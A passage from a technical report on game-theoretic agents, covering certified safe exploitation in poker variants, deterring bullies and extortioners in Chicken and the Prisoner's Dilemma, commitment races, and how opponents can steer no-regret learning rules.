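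Li and Huang tested the certificates with three hostile opponents. One computed an exact best response every time the agent changed strategy. Another showed an obvious weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it and then punished the agent. The last played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. Over a total of 36,000 hands of Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and Liar's Dice, the agent's average payoff never fell below the certified limit by more than the permitted numerical error of 0.005 chips. Since the limit follows from a short proof, the result mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

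The comparison with an agent that had no budget is more informative. Against the opponent that set a trap, the agent without a budget lost 1.25 chips a hand and CS-RNR lost 0.009. Against the constant best-responder, the agent without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand, while CS-RNR lost an average of 0.063 on its worst hand.

The budget applies to each hand, so the total permitted loss grows with the number of hands. Over 800 hands, a budget of 0.15 allows an average total loss of up to 120 chips. Müller and colleagues' method would keep the limit constant regardless of match length. CS-RNR lost far less than its budget allowed in these tests, but a designer concerned about the total can cap it by setting the budget to the acceptable total loss divided by the number of hands.

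The coarse list of values for $p$ can also waste part of the budget. Suppose CS-RNR played Rock-Paper-Scissors with a perfect model of the mostly-scissors player and a budget of 0.15. At $p = 0.5$ the restricted response is uniform, and at $p = 0.7$ its exploitability is 1/3, so the agent would reject the second response, play uniformly and win nothing. A strategy on the frontier would gain 0.12 within the same budget. In this game, the agent could recover that gain by mixing the rejected strategy with uniform play and certifying the result. Poker has many more situations, so its frontier has many more corners and the jumps between them matter less.

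### Slow confirmation

CS-RNR made a clear profit against only 13 of the 24 opponents, and its average gain was 18% of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge. The main obstacle was too little data. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations of the relevant pool, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155. In a separate test with longer matches, the agent began to exploit 1 of the 12 slightly deviating opponents within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. At 5,000 hands, it also lost to two of them, but only by about 0.002 chips a hand.

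Large but rare mistakes are just as hard to exploit. In the bigger version of Leduc, Li and Huang tested three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. The situation in which they made these mistakes came up so rarely that CS-RNR never confirmed them in 800 hands, and it gained nothing.

Requiring less evidence would let the agent detect patterns sooner, and the certificate would still cap its loss. The agent would also act on more false patterns, which could turn some gains into small losses. Because the loss is capped, the designer can choose the evidence threshold based on profit, by testing different thresholds against likely opponents.

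### Larger games, changing opponents and more players

The full-tree check takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it has to visit the whole game. Li and Huang leave certificates for full-sized poker to future work, because these would need a trustworthy estimate of the best reply instead of an exact calculation. Recomputing a restricted response for an entire large game every time the model changes is also too slow. Strong poker programs therefore prepare a complete strategy, called a blueprint, in advance and refine it only for the part of the game they have reached. With two players, established methods can do this without making the blueprint more exploitable.

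*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with opponents that change during a session. Its agent has a fixed default policy and a budget that limits its total departure from that policy over the session. Before each departure, the agent estimates how much it might lose now and how much future profit it would give up by using some of the budget. It returns to the default if the opponent's recent actions differ too much from the longer record.

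In Leduc, this agent scored 0.072 higher than its default against a pool of weak opponents and 0.013 lower against its most difficult opponent. It captured 78% of the valuable opportunities late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future value of its budget. In a simplified form of two-player no-limit hold'em, it gained 0.043 big blinds per hand.

The budget in SafeAdapt-Poker measures how different two strategies are, using KL divergence, not how much the agent can lose. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, playing rock 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3 is as far from uniform play as playing rock 2/3 and paper 1/3, but the version with paper is twice as exploitable and gains half as much against the mostly-scissors player. Hu and colleagues do estimate losses separately and screen their controllers in practice sessions before using them. This protection depends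 on future opponents resembling those in practice, whereas CS-RNR's certificate covers any opponent.

The reasoning behind safety in two-player games fails with three or more players, because one opponent's gain need not be the agent's loss. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example in which an agent changes its action and still earns 0, while one opponent loses 1 and the other gains 1. The opponent that lost can now earn 1 more by changing its own action, so the players are further from equilibrium even though the agent's payoff is the same.

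They solve this with another certificate, which bounds how much a refinement can raise the largest gain available to any single player from changing strategy alone. The bound is the sum of four terms: the value the blueprint did not capture, errors in the new solution, what each opponent could gain by best-responding to the change, and any change in the players' combined payoff. The last term is zero in poker when the house takes no fee.

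Without a certificate, refining the strategy in three-player games made it noticeably worse in 80% of cases in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc. The certificate check rejected every harmful change, and the agent kept its blueprint in those cases. It also rejected many harmless changes, accepting only 41% of standard refinements in Kuhn poker, compared with 86% in Leduc. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, while the refinement took 170 minutes.

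*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) brings opponent models into games with more than two players by extending the restricted Nash response. It assumes that each opponent follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise best-responds to all the other players. The definition also covers general-sum games, but finding such a strategy is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Neither this approach nor Li and Huang's certificate restores the full protection of two-player zero-sum games. The certificate covers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it doesn't limit what the agent could lose if two opponents changed together.

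## Responding to an opponent committed to an extreme demand

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that can predict its opponent's play only has to decide how much to rely on the forecast. In Chicken, an agent facing a driver who always goes straight does best to swerve, which earns it 1 instead of 0. But if others know the agent will respond this way, they can gain by always going straight too. They then earn 4 a round and the agent earns 1, whereas each would earn 3 if both swerved.

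### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied how to make such demands. Their interest came from US spectrum auctions, where the law forbids bidders to make deals with each other, but they can still threaten retaliation through their bids. Littman and Stone wrote two simple strategies for steering an opponent that learns to best-respond.

*Bully* finds the opponent's best response $b(i)$ to each of its own actions $i$ and then always plays

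$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, u_1(i, b(i)).$$

Bully is a leader that can commit only to a single action. In Chicken, it goes straight, but it isn't always aggressive. In a game where both players earn the most by cooperating, it cooperates.

*Godfather* picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, such as mutual swerving in Chicken, which gives each player 3 when the security level is 1. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after every round in which the opponent played the other half. After any other round, it plays whatever holds the opponent to its security level. In Chicken, Godfather therefore swerves in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, even when going straight means crashing.

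Littman and Stone tested both strategies against *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Chicken, each player scored 3 if both swerved and 1 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player scored 1.5 and the other scored 3.5. Bully averaged about 3.37 over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. The learners chose at random 10% of the time, so they went straight in at least 5% of rounds. If they swerved in all the others, Bully would average 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, so the learners must have swerved almost every time they weren't choosing at random.

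Godfather averaged 2.85 against a learner with no memory and 2.95 against one that remembered its own last action. It earned less than Bully but left the learner far better off. It is also safer when the opponent may be using the same strategy, because two Godfathers both swerve, while two Bullies crash every round.

### Why the opponent insists

Drivers may go straight every time for different reasons. A *fixed* opponent, such as a rock or a program with no other action, would do so whatever anyone else did. A *strategic* opponent does so because it expects the other driver to swerve, which makes it a bully in the ordinary sense. Resistance can change a strategic opponent's behaviour, but it only loses points against a fixed one.

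In the game of Chicken, an agent that always swerves can't distinguish an opponent that never swerves from one that goes straight only when this will make the other player swerve. *Modal Chicken*, a forum post about programs that can read each other's source code, gives an example. NerveBot never swerves. CarefulBot swerves only if it can prove that its opponent won't. AstuteBot reasons about what its opponent can prove, and goes straight if this will make the opponent swerve. According to the post, whose author is unsure of the proofs, NerveBot and AstuteBot both go straight against CarefulBot. Against NerveBot, AstuteBot swerves, while a second NerveBot goes straight and crashes.

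Several kinds of evidence can therefore help:

- **Its record against others who don't yield.** A driver who also crashes into rocks is probably fixed. One who goes straight only against known swervers is probably strategic.
- **When the demand began.** If an opponent used to swerve and stopped after the agent's habits became known, it is probably responding to those habits.
- **Its response to costs.** A strategic opponent should insist less often as crashes become more expensive or more frequent.
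- **Who chose its strategy, and why.** A program may be unable to change during a match, but its designer may have chosen it because rivals were expected to swerve.

The last case is awkward because the program is fixed and its designer is strategic. Resisting the demand can't change the program's behaviour, but it may affect which program the designer enters next time.

Strategic opponents also have a reason to appear committed to a fixed strategy. Littman and Stone observe that Chicken rewards acting stupid, and that two clever players may each put off learning for as long as possible, hoping the other will learn first. The player facing the demand can use the same tactic, because a bully has less reason to threaten a player it believes cannot learn from threats.

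### How much resistance is enough

An agent doesn't have to crash every time to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose it swerves for drivers who swerve, but goes straight with probability $r$ against a driver committed to going straight. The committed driver then earns $4(1-r)$ on average, which is less than the 3 it could get from mutual swerving when

$$4(1-r) < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 1/4.$$

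Resisting lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to $1-r$. At $r = 0.26$, the driver who insists averages 2.96 and the agent averages 0.74. Crashing every time would also deter a strategic opponent, but the agent would lose almost four times as much against a fixed one.

The same method works for dividing a sum of money. One player demands a share of 10 units, and the other either accepts or rejects the demand, leaving both with nothing. If the responder considers an even split fair, it can accept a demand for $d > 5$ units with probability just under $5/d$, so that the demanding player receives slightly less than 5 on average. The table shows the limiting values.

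| Demand | Chance of accepting | Responder's average | Cost compared with always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The responder is more likely to refuse larger demands, so small disagreements about fairness prevent few deals. If someone demands 5.5 because they sincerely believe it is fair, the responder would refuse about 9% of the time. A responder that rejected every demand above 5 would lose all of those deals.

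These probabilities apply to an opponent that makes one demand and sticks to it. In repeated play, an opponent could instead alternate between going straight and swerving. Suppose the agent goes straight with probability $r$ after each round in which the opponent went straight, and otherwise swerves. The alternating opponent then earns 4 in one round and an average of $3 - 2r$ in the next, or $3.5 - r$ per round. With $r = 0.26$ that is 3.24, which is more than the 3 it would earn from mutual swerving. To deter alternation, the agent needs an $r$ above 1/2, which lowers its own payoff by more than half a point per round against an opponent that always goes straight.

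A designer can also compute the best punishment directly. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* proposes choosing the behaviour that earns the agent the most while still punishing the other player enough, assuming that the other player best-responds. For example, an agent that wants to hold a bully to an average of at most 2 in Chicken can commit, as before, to going straight 51% of the time. If the bully best-responds, it averages 1.98 and the agent averages 3.51.

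With this punishment, the agent makes an extreme demand of its own, which is profitable only if the bully best-responds. If the bully keeps going straight, the agent averages 0.49.

### Resisting for a trial period

In a long match, the agent can resist for a while to see whether the opponent changes course. Suppose it has 100 rounds left and goes straight in the first 10. In each crash, it forgoes the 1 it could have earned by swerving, for a total of 10. If the opponent then moves to mutual swerving, the agent gains an extra 2 in each of the other 90 rounds, for a total of 180. The trial raises the agent's expected total payoff if the chance of success exceeds 10/180, or about 5.6%. With only 20 rounds left, the chance would have to be above 50%.

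The relevant figure is the chance that resistance makes the opponent change, so the agent has to allow for the possibility that it is fixed. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be fixed or strategic, and that a strategic opponent has a 20% chance of conceding after each crash. After 10 crashes without a concession, the probability that it is strategic has fallen to

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{1 + 0.8^{10}} \approx 9.7\%.$$

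One more crash still loses the agent only 1 point, and it has a 1.9% chance of gaining 2 points in every one of the remaining 89 rounds, an expected gain of about 3.4 points. With these numbers, the agent should resist until the 16th crash and then swerve for the rest of the match. By then, 97% of strategic opponents would have conceded. Against a fixed opponent, the agent would have lost 16 points.

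Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, showed what can happen to a learner that gives up too early. They tested two general-purpose learners in a version of Chicken with this report's payoffs, except that mutual swerving gave each player 2 instead of 3. One learner, AIξ, estimates how its opponent's moves depend on the previous round and plans about eight rounds ahead. The other, FoE ("Follow or Explore"), chooses among 16 simple rules. It usually follows one that has done well, sometimes tries one at random, and keeps each choice for several rounds.

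AIξ and FoE both faced a stubborn opponent that swerved only after the learner had gone straight three times in a row. AIξ gave in and swerved. Going straight would have lost it 3 points over three crashes, but it would have regained them in the next round, when the opponent would have swerved and AIξ would have earned 4 points instead of 1. AIξ did beat an opponent that swerved after two crashes. FoE learned far more slowly but explored enough to beat the more stubborn opponent too.

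AIξ usually won its matches against FoE. FoE played almost at random at first, so AIξ quickly learned to go straight and FoE had to adapt. In a minority of matches, FoE happened to go straight often enough early on that AIξ gave way instead. Fast learning therefore helped against an opponent that was still undecided, but hurt against one that would give way only to a persistent player.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

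A player can also make an extreme demand without always taking the same action. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that cooperate just often enough to make the other player want to cooperate, while keeping most of the benefit. Press and Dyson used the game's most common payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

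Let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the long-run average payoffs of the extortioner and the other player. The extortioner picks an *extortion factor* $\chi$ greater than 1 and enforces

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1).$$

With $\chi = 3$, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as the other player does, however the other player behaves. To achieve this, the extortioner looks only at the last round and cooperates with probability

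- $1 - 2\phi(\chi-1)$ after both cooperated,
- $1 - \phi(4\chi+1)$ after only it cooperated,
- $\phi(\chi+4)$ after only the other player cooperated,
- $0$ after both defected.

$\phi$ sets how strongly the extortioner reacts and can be any number above 0 and up to $1/(4\chi+1)$. The table uses $\chi = 3$ and $\phi = 1/26$.

| Extortioner, other | Payoffs | $(u_X - 1) - 3(u_Y - 1)$ | Change in chance of cooperating | New chance |
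|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth column, the chance of cooperating counts as 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. In each row, the change is the third column divided by 26. Over a long match, the changes must average zero because the extortioner's overall rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The third column must therefore average zero too, which is the relation the extortioner is designed to enforce. Press and Dyson proved this using determinants, so they called the wider family *zero-determinant strategies*.

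Since the payoffs rise and fall together, the other player can raise its own average only by raising the extortioner's by more. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which gives

$$s_X = \frac{2 + 13\chi}{2 + 3\chi}, \qquad s_Y = \frac{12 + 3\chi}{2 + 3\chi}.$$

At $\chi = 3$, the extortioner gets 3.73 and the other player 1.91. In simulations with $\chi = 5$, Press and Dyson let the other player improve its score in small steps. In every run, that player ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

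Press and Dyson also saw that the right reply depends on whether the extortioner is paying attention. If it has set its strategy and stopped watching ("gone to lunch"), the other player gains nothing by defecting. If it is still watching, refusing to cooperate may persuade it to accept a smaller extortion factor. They advise the extortioner to stop watching if its opponent merely adapts, and to keep watching if the opponent might be resisting on purpose.

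Extortion is harder to recognise than a driver who never swerves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) notes that extortion is defined by an exact algebraic relation between a strategy's probabilities, and an agent can only estimate those probabilities from play. The exact result also assumes an endless match. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) describes the theory as still incomplete for games in which later rounds count for less and for strategies with long memories.

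### A strategy that doesn't bend

The relation that protects the extortioner also makes it lose more than the other player when that player resists. At $\chi = 3$, the extortioner loses three points for every point the other player gives up. The other player can therefore adopt a fixed strategy of its own that makes extortion unprofitable.

One such strategy always cooperates after the extortioner has cooperated. After the extortioner defects, it cooperates 18% of the time if it had cooperated itself, and 36% of the time if both had defected. This strategy enforces a different relation,

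$$s_X - 3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(s_Y - 3),$$

so both players get 3 or both get less. Combining the two relations gives the average payoffs when the strategies meet. The table compares them with what happens if the other player simply cooperates every time.

| Extortion factor | Against full cooperation: extortioner, other | Against the unbending strategy: extortioner, other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
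| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.71, 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.43, 1.29 |

Against full cooperation, the extortioner earns more by raising its extortion factor. Against the unbending strategy, each increase lowers its payoff, so an extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own payoff should settle at 1, where both players get 3. If the extortioner's factor is fixed at 3, however, the unbending strategy lowers the other player's payoff by 0.41 a round with no benefit in return.

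### People facing extortioners

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 German biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Half played an extortionate program with a factor of 1.5 or 3. The rest played a generous program, which gave them a similar incentive to cooperate but was not designed to earn more than they did. The more generous of these programs was the unbending strategy described above.

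The extortionate programs beat the students they played against. The program with a factor of 3 averaged 19 euro cents a round, while its opponents averaged about 13. But students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs, compared with 68% with generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

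Resisting the stronger extortioner cost the students money. Each 10-point reduction in a student's cooperation rate cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents. The ratio of these losses, 2.6, is close to the 3 that the theory predicts. The students may not have had enough time to learn that cooperating paid, but Hilbe and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, because people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. More than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their choices.

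People may resist less when they believe that the opponent can't respond. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), participants played longer games and knew that they faced a computer. By the end, they cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This fits the idea that people punish an opponent to change its behavior. But the longer games also gave participants more time to find the best response, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

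Resistance can also fail against a strategic opponent with other reasons to insist on its demand. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) offered human players a €10 bonus for outscoring their partners. Partners of extortionate players often defected in protest, reducing their own earnings, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners would have earned less than generous players without the bonus, but earned more with it. Their partners could see the game's payoffs but could not offset the bonus. An agent estimating an opponent's chance of conceding therefore needs to consider everything the opponent could gain, including rewards from outside the game.

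The players' relative power also matters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had a stronger position than their partners. When players could be replaced, those in the stronger position who turned to extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort each other in several settings but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other settings, the attempts destroyed cooperation. In Chicken, going straight while the other driver swerves is a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, so bullies may be harder to discourage there than in many other games.

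### Part of the environment, or a reply to the agent's policy?

Some hold that an agent should treat a committed opponent like any other fact about the world. On this view, a driver who will go straight whatever happens is no different from a fallen tree, because neither can be deterred. Once the agent knows about the commitment, it can only choose between swerving for a payoff of 1 and crashing for a payoff of 0. If it crashes, it gives up a point for an influence it doesn't have in this encounter.

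The opposing view is that the agent's policy helped to create the situation. Opponents make extreme demands because others give in to them, whereas a tree falls across a road regardless of how drivers respond. On this view, a designer should compare policies by the opponents each would attract, instead of choosing the best action after the opponent has committed.

The disagreement is partly about how common each kind of opponent is. Suppose that a share $s$ of the committed drivers an agent would meet are strategic, and would swerve if they expected resistance. By going straight against committed drivers slightly more than a quarter of the time, the agent turns its payoff with the strategic ones from 1 into 3. It loses about 1/4 with the fixed ones. Resistance pays if

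$$2s > \tfrac{1}{4}(1-s), \quad \text{or} \quad s > 1/9.$$

This low threshold favours resistance, but it depends on strategic drivers learning the agent's policy, and believing it, before they commit. If the agent is anonymous, or if its rivals committed before anyone had heard of it, resisting gains nothing. A designer therefore has much more reason to build in resistance if the agent will have many encounters with people who study it than if it will play only once.

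An agent that resists extreme demands can safely make an exception for truly fixed opponents, such as a rock in its path, only if it can check why an opponent is fixed as well as whether it is. Otherwise, a bully would try to get the same treatment, perhaps by deleting its own ability to swerve.

### Commitment races

If agents best-respond to any commitment they learn about, each has a reason to commit before the others do. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the resulting problem in 2019 and called it *commitment races*. An agent that can predict its rival by reasoning may learn of the rival's commitment without observing it, and will then want to give way. It can avoid this by committing before it thinks about the rival.

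The race therefore rewards agents for thinking less, just as the observer in Chicken did better by covering its eyes. A simple agent that commits at once can beat a sophisticated one that first works out what everyone else will do. Hasty commitments are also likely to be bad, and two agents that rush to commit to going straight will crash.

One response is to accept an extreme demand too rarely for it to be worth making. If an opponent demands 8 of 10 units and the agent accepts less than 5/8 of the time, the demand earns less than an even split on average, no matter who committed first. An agent known to respond this way has no reason to avoid learning about a commitment, and its rivals gain nothing by rushing to make one.

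Updateless decision theory generalizes this reply. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy based on what it believed before it knew anything about its opponent, then follows that policy whatever it learns. Suppose the policy with the highest expected payoff is to go straight against committed drivers 26% of the time. The agent then goes straight with 26% probability even after it has confirmed that the driver in front of it won't swerve. It accepts a worse result in that encounter so that it meets fewer such drivers.

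An updateless agent's performance depends on its initial beliefs. If it initially believes that fewer than one in nine committed drivers is strategic, it will swerve for all of them, and strategic drivers can exploit it. If it overestimates the share of strategic drivers, it will keep crashing into fixed ones. An agent that revises its policy as it learns could correct either mistake, but rivals could then influence its policy by choosing what to let it learn. Nobody has found a general rule for when to stop learning and hold firm.

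A further objection is that the opponent can reason in the same way. A driver may insist on going straight because it believes that compromising would reduce its bargaining power, which is the same reason the agent resists. Neither is trying to best-respond, so neither gives way and they crash. Nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in, but opponents who carry out their threats anyway can still hurt it badly.

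When two players each resist a demand they consider unfair, how much they lose depends on how they resist. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and each believes it deserves 6. If both refuse anything less, they get nothing. If each instead refuses only often enough to make the other's demand unprofitable, it can accept a demand for 6 from a player it thinks deserves 4 up to 4/6 of the time, so about two thirds of deals still go through.

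Partial resistance also makes it easier to recover from mistakes. When two Godfathers play Chicken and one goes straight by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns retaliating indefinitely, with an average payoff of 2.5 each. A second mistake can leave both going straight forever. If they retaliate only 51% of the time, the retaliation that follows a single mistake has a 49% chance of ending in each round.

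The players can also try to agree before either resists. In Chicken, two programs could first check whether both are willing to swerve, and resist only if the check fails. This works if they have compatible ideas of a fair outcome, but two players who resist each other may not have them.

If they can't agree on that, they may still be able to agree to make crashes less harmful. Suppose a crash paid each driver 0.5 instead of 0, while going straight against a swerving driver still paid 4. The agent would have to resist a committed driver slightly more often to deter it, 29% of the time instead of 25%. But the agent would lose half as much in each crash, so its average loss against a driver who never gives way would fall from 0.25 to 0.14.

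## Keeping one's own learning rule from being steered

A learning agent can randomise every move and still be predictable, because a fixed rule sets its probabilities from the history of play. An opponent that knows the rule and has seen the same history can calculate those probabilities and how its own next moves will change them. It can then accept a poor result now to get the learner into a position that benefits the opponent later. Researchers call this *steering* or manipulating the learner.

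### Random moves from a predictable rule

A learner has good reason to randomise. If its rule is deterministic, an opponent that knows the rule can make the learner's chosen action earn 0 in every round while every other action would have earned 1. Hartline uses this argument to show that every deterministic rule can incur a regret of at least half a point per round.

*Multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge or exponential weights, is a standard rule that does randomise. It plays action $a$ with probability

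$$\frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_b (1+\epsilon)^{U_b/h}},$$

where $U_a$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned so far, $h$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, $h$ is 2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a throw that is 20 points ahead of another is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times as likely.

For $k$ actions and $n$ rounds, setting $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln k / n}$ keeps the average regret below $2h\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, which shrinks to zero as the match gets longer. A rule with this property is called a *no-regret* rule.

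Multiplicative weights is also *mean-based*. A mean-based rule gives a probability of at most $\gamma$ to any action whose average payoff so far is more than $\gamma$ below the best action's average. Here $\gamma$ is a small number that shrinks as the match gets longer. Fictitious play fits the definition with $\gamma = 0$. These rules give the first round as much weight as the latest one, so early payoffs affect their choices for a long time.

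### Beating the Stackelberg value

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) built a game in which slow forgetting is a disadvantage. The version below sets one small payoff to 0.1. The leader knows the learner's rule and, unlike the leaders in earlier sections, can change its strategy during the match. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
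|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader had to commit to one mixture, the most it could earn (its Stackelberg value) would be 0. Suppose it plays Up with probability $p$:

- If $p$ is below 1/2, the learner's best response is Mid and the leader gets −2.
- If $p$ is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the best response is Right and the leader gets $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0.
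- If $p$ is higher still, the best response is Left and the leader gets 0.

The leader can do much better by playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. Suppose for simplicity that the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows these running totals.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner has just been playing | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
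| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

From round 501, the best response is Mid, which would earn the learner 1 a round. But Mid's total fell to −500 in the first half, and it takes the whole second half to recover. Until then, first Left and then Right has a higher total. The learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each of them, so it averages 0.9 a round over the match.

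The learner ends with no regret. It earned 50 points from Left, lost them when the leader switched, and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450.

Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities gradually, so it is harder to steer in a short match. With the learning rate given above, the same plan earns the leader about 0.26 a round over 1,000 rounds, because the learner still has a 31% chance of avoiding Left at the end of the first half. Over 100,000 rounds, the plan earns about 0.80 a round.

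Deng and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, a leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. This limit on steering doesn't protect the learner in Chicken, which has only two actions, because the leader's Stackelberg value there is already 4, the highest payoff in the game.

Learning rules are easier to exploit in auctions. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller that knows a buyer uses a mean-based rule can take the buyer's entire gain from trading by changing the terms of sale over time.

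### Learners that move in small steps

Chang and Kaelbling (2001), in *Playing is believing*, demonstrated steering much earlier, against the policy hill-climbing (PHC) learner. PHC estimates each action's reward and shifts probability in small steps towards the best one. Their program, PHC-Exploiter, uses the learner's recent moves to estimate its current strategy and step size.

They tested it in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. The exploiter wins a point if the coins differ, and the learner wins a point if they match. Play goes in a cycle:

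1. The learner starts out showing heads every time. The exploiter shows tails and wins, and the learner gradually shifts towards tails.
2. When the learner reaches 50% tails, the exploiter stops winning. It moves gradually from tails back to an even mixture, so the learner keeps shifting towards tails. The exploiter loses a little during this phase.
3. Once the learner shows tails every time, the exploiter switches to heads at once, and the cycle repeats with the sides reversed.

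If the learner takes one unit of time to go from all heads to all tails, the exploiter gains 1/4 in the first half of that time and loses 1/12 in the second, so it can average 1/6 a round. In a test of 100,000 rounds against WoLF-PHC, a PHC variant that changes its step size depending on whether it is winning, the exploiter averaged only 0.08 because it had to estimate its opponent's strategy and step size.

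A no-regret rule would have prevented this loss. In matching pennies, at least one of the two actions would have earned 0 or more if played every round, so a learner that loses 0.08 a round has regret of at least 0.08 a round.

A rule that has low regret over every stretch of the match avoids the slow forgetting of mean-based learners, but *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) shows that fast adaptation alone doesn't prevent steering. In its example, each player has three actions, and the learner does best by playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2 and 1 against 3. The results are the same as if the leader earned 1 for matching the learner's action and 0 otherwise, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 1/3.

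The learner moves its probabilities in small steps towards whichever action would earn more. When the learner is playing action 1, the leader plays 1 too, and the learner gradually moves to 2. The leader then switches to 2 and follows the learner round the circle. During each move, the probability of a match falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the leader earns 1/2 on average.

According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), each of these moves is short enough to keep the regret it causes within the learner's guarantee. Over a full cycle, the learner earns an average of 1/2 a round, the same as any fixed action would have earned. But if it had played action 2 whenever it played action 1, it would have averaged 3/4 in those rounds.

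### Why swap regret protects a learner

*Swap regret* measures how much more a player would have earned by replacing every use of each action with some other action. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the leader played Down in all of them. Playing Mid in those rounds would have earned the learner 450 more points, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round, although its ordinary regret is zero.

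In the long run, a leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with vanishing swap regret. Hartline gives a short proof.

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which it played $b$, and $\rho_b$ how much more per round the best replacement for $b$ would have earned in them. The average swap regret is $r = \sum_b \beta_b \rho_b$.
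2. If $\rho_b = 0$, then $b$ was a best response to the leader's mixture of actions in those rounds. By the definition of the Stackelberg value, the leader averaged at most $V$ in them.
3. If $\rho_b$ is positive, the leader may have earned more. The most it can earn while $b$ stays within $\rho_b$ of a best response is the solution of a linear program, and relaxing the constraint by $\rho_b$ adds only a limited amount. The leader therefore averaged at most $V + C\rho_b$, where $C$ depends only on the game.
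4. Averaging over all the rounds gives

$$\sum_b \beta_b (V + C\rho_b) = V + Cr.$$

The leader's advantage shrinks to zero as $r$ does. In the example, $V = 0$ and $C = 2$, so a swap regret of 0.45 limits the leader to 0.9 a round, which is exactly what it earned.

Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret:

1. Run a separate copy of the rule for each action. Each copy recommends a mixture.
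2. Find probabilities that reproduce themselves. If the learner picks a copy with these probabilities and follows its recommendation, it must end up playing each action with the same probability as it picked that action's copy.
3. After each round, scale the payoffs given to each copy by the probability with which the learner played that copy's action.

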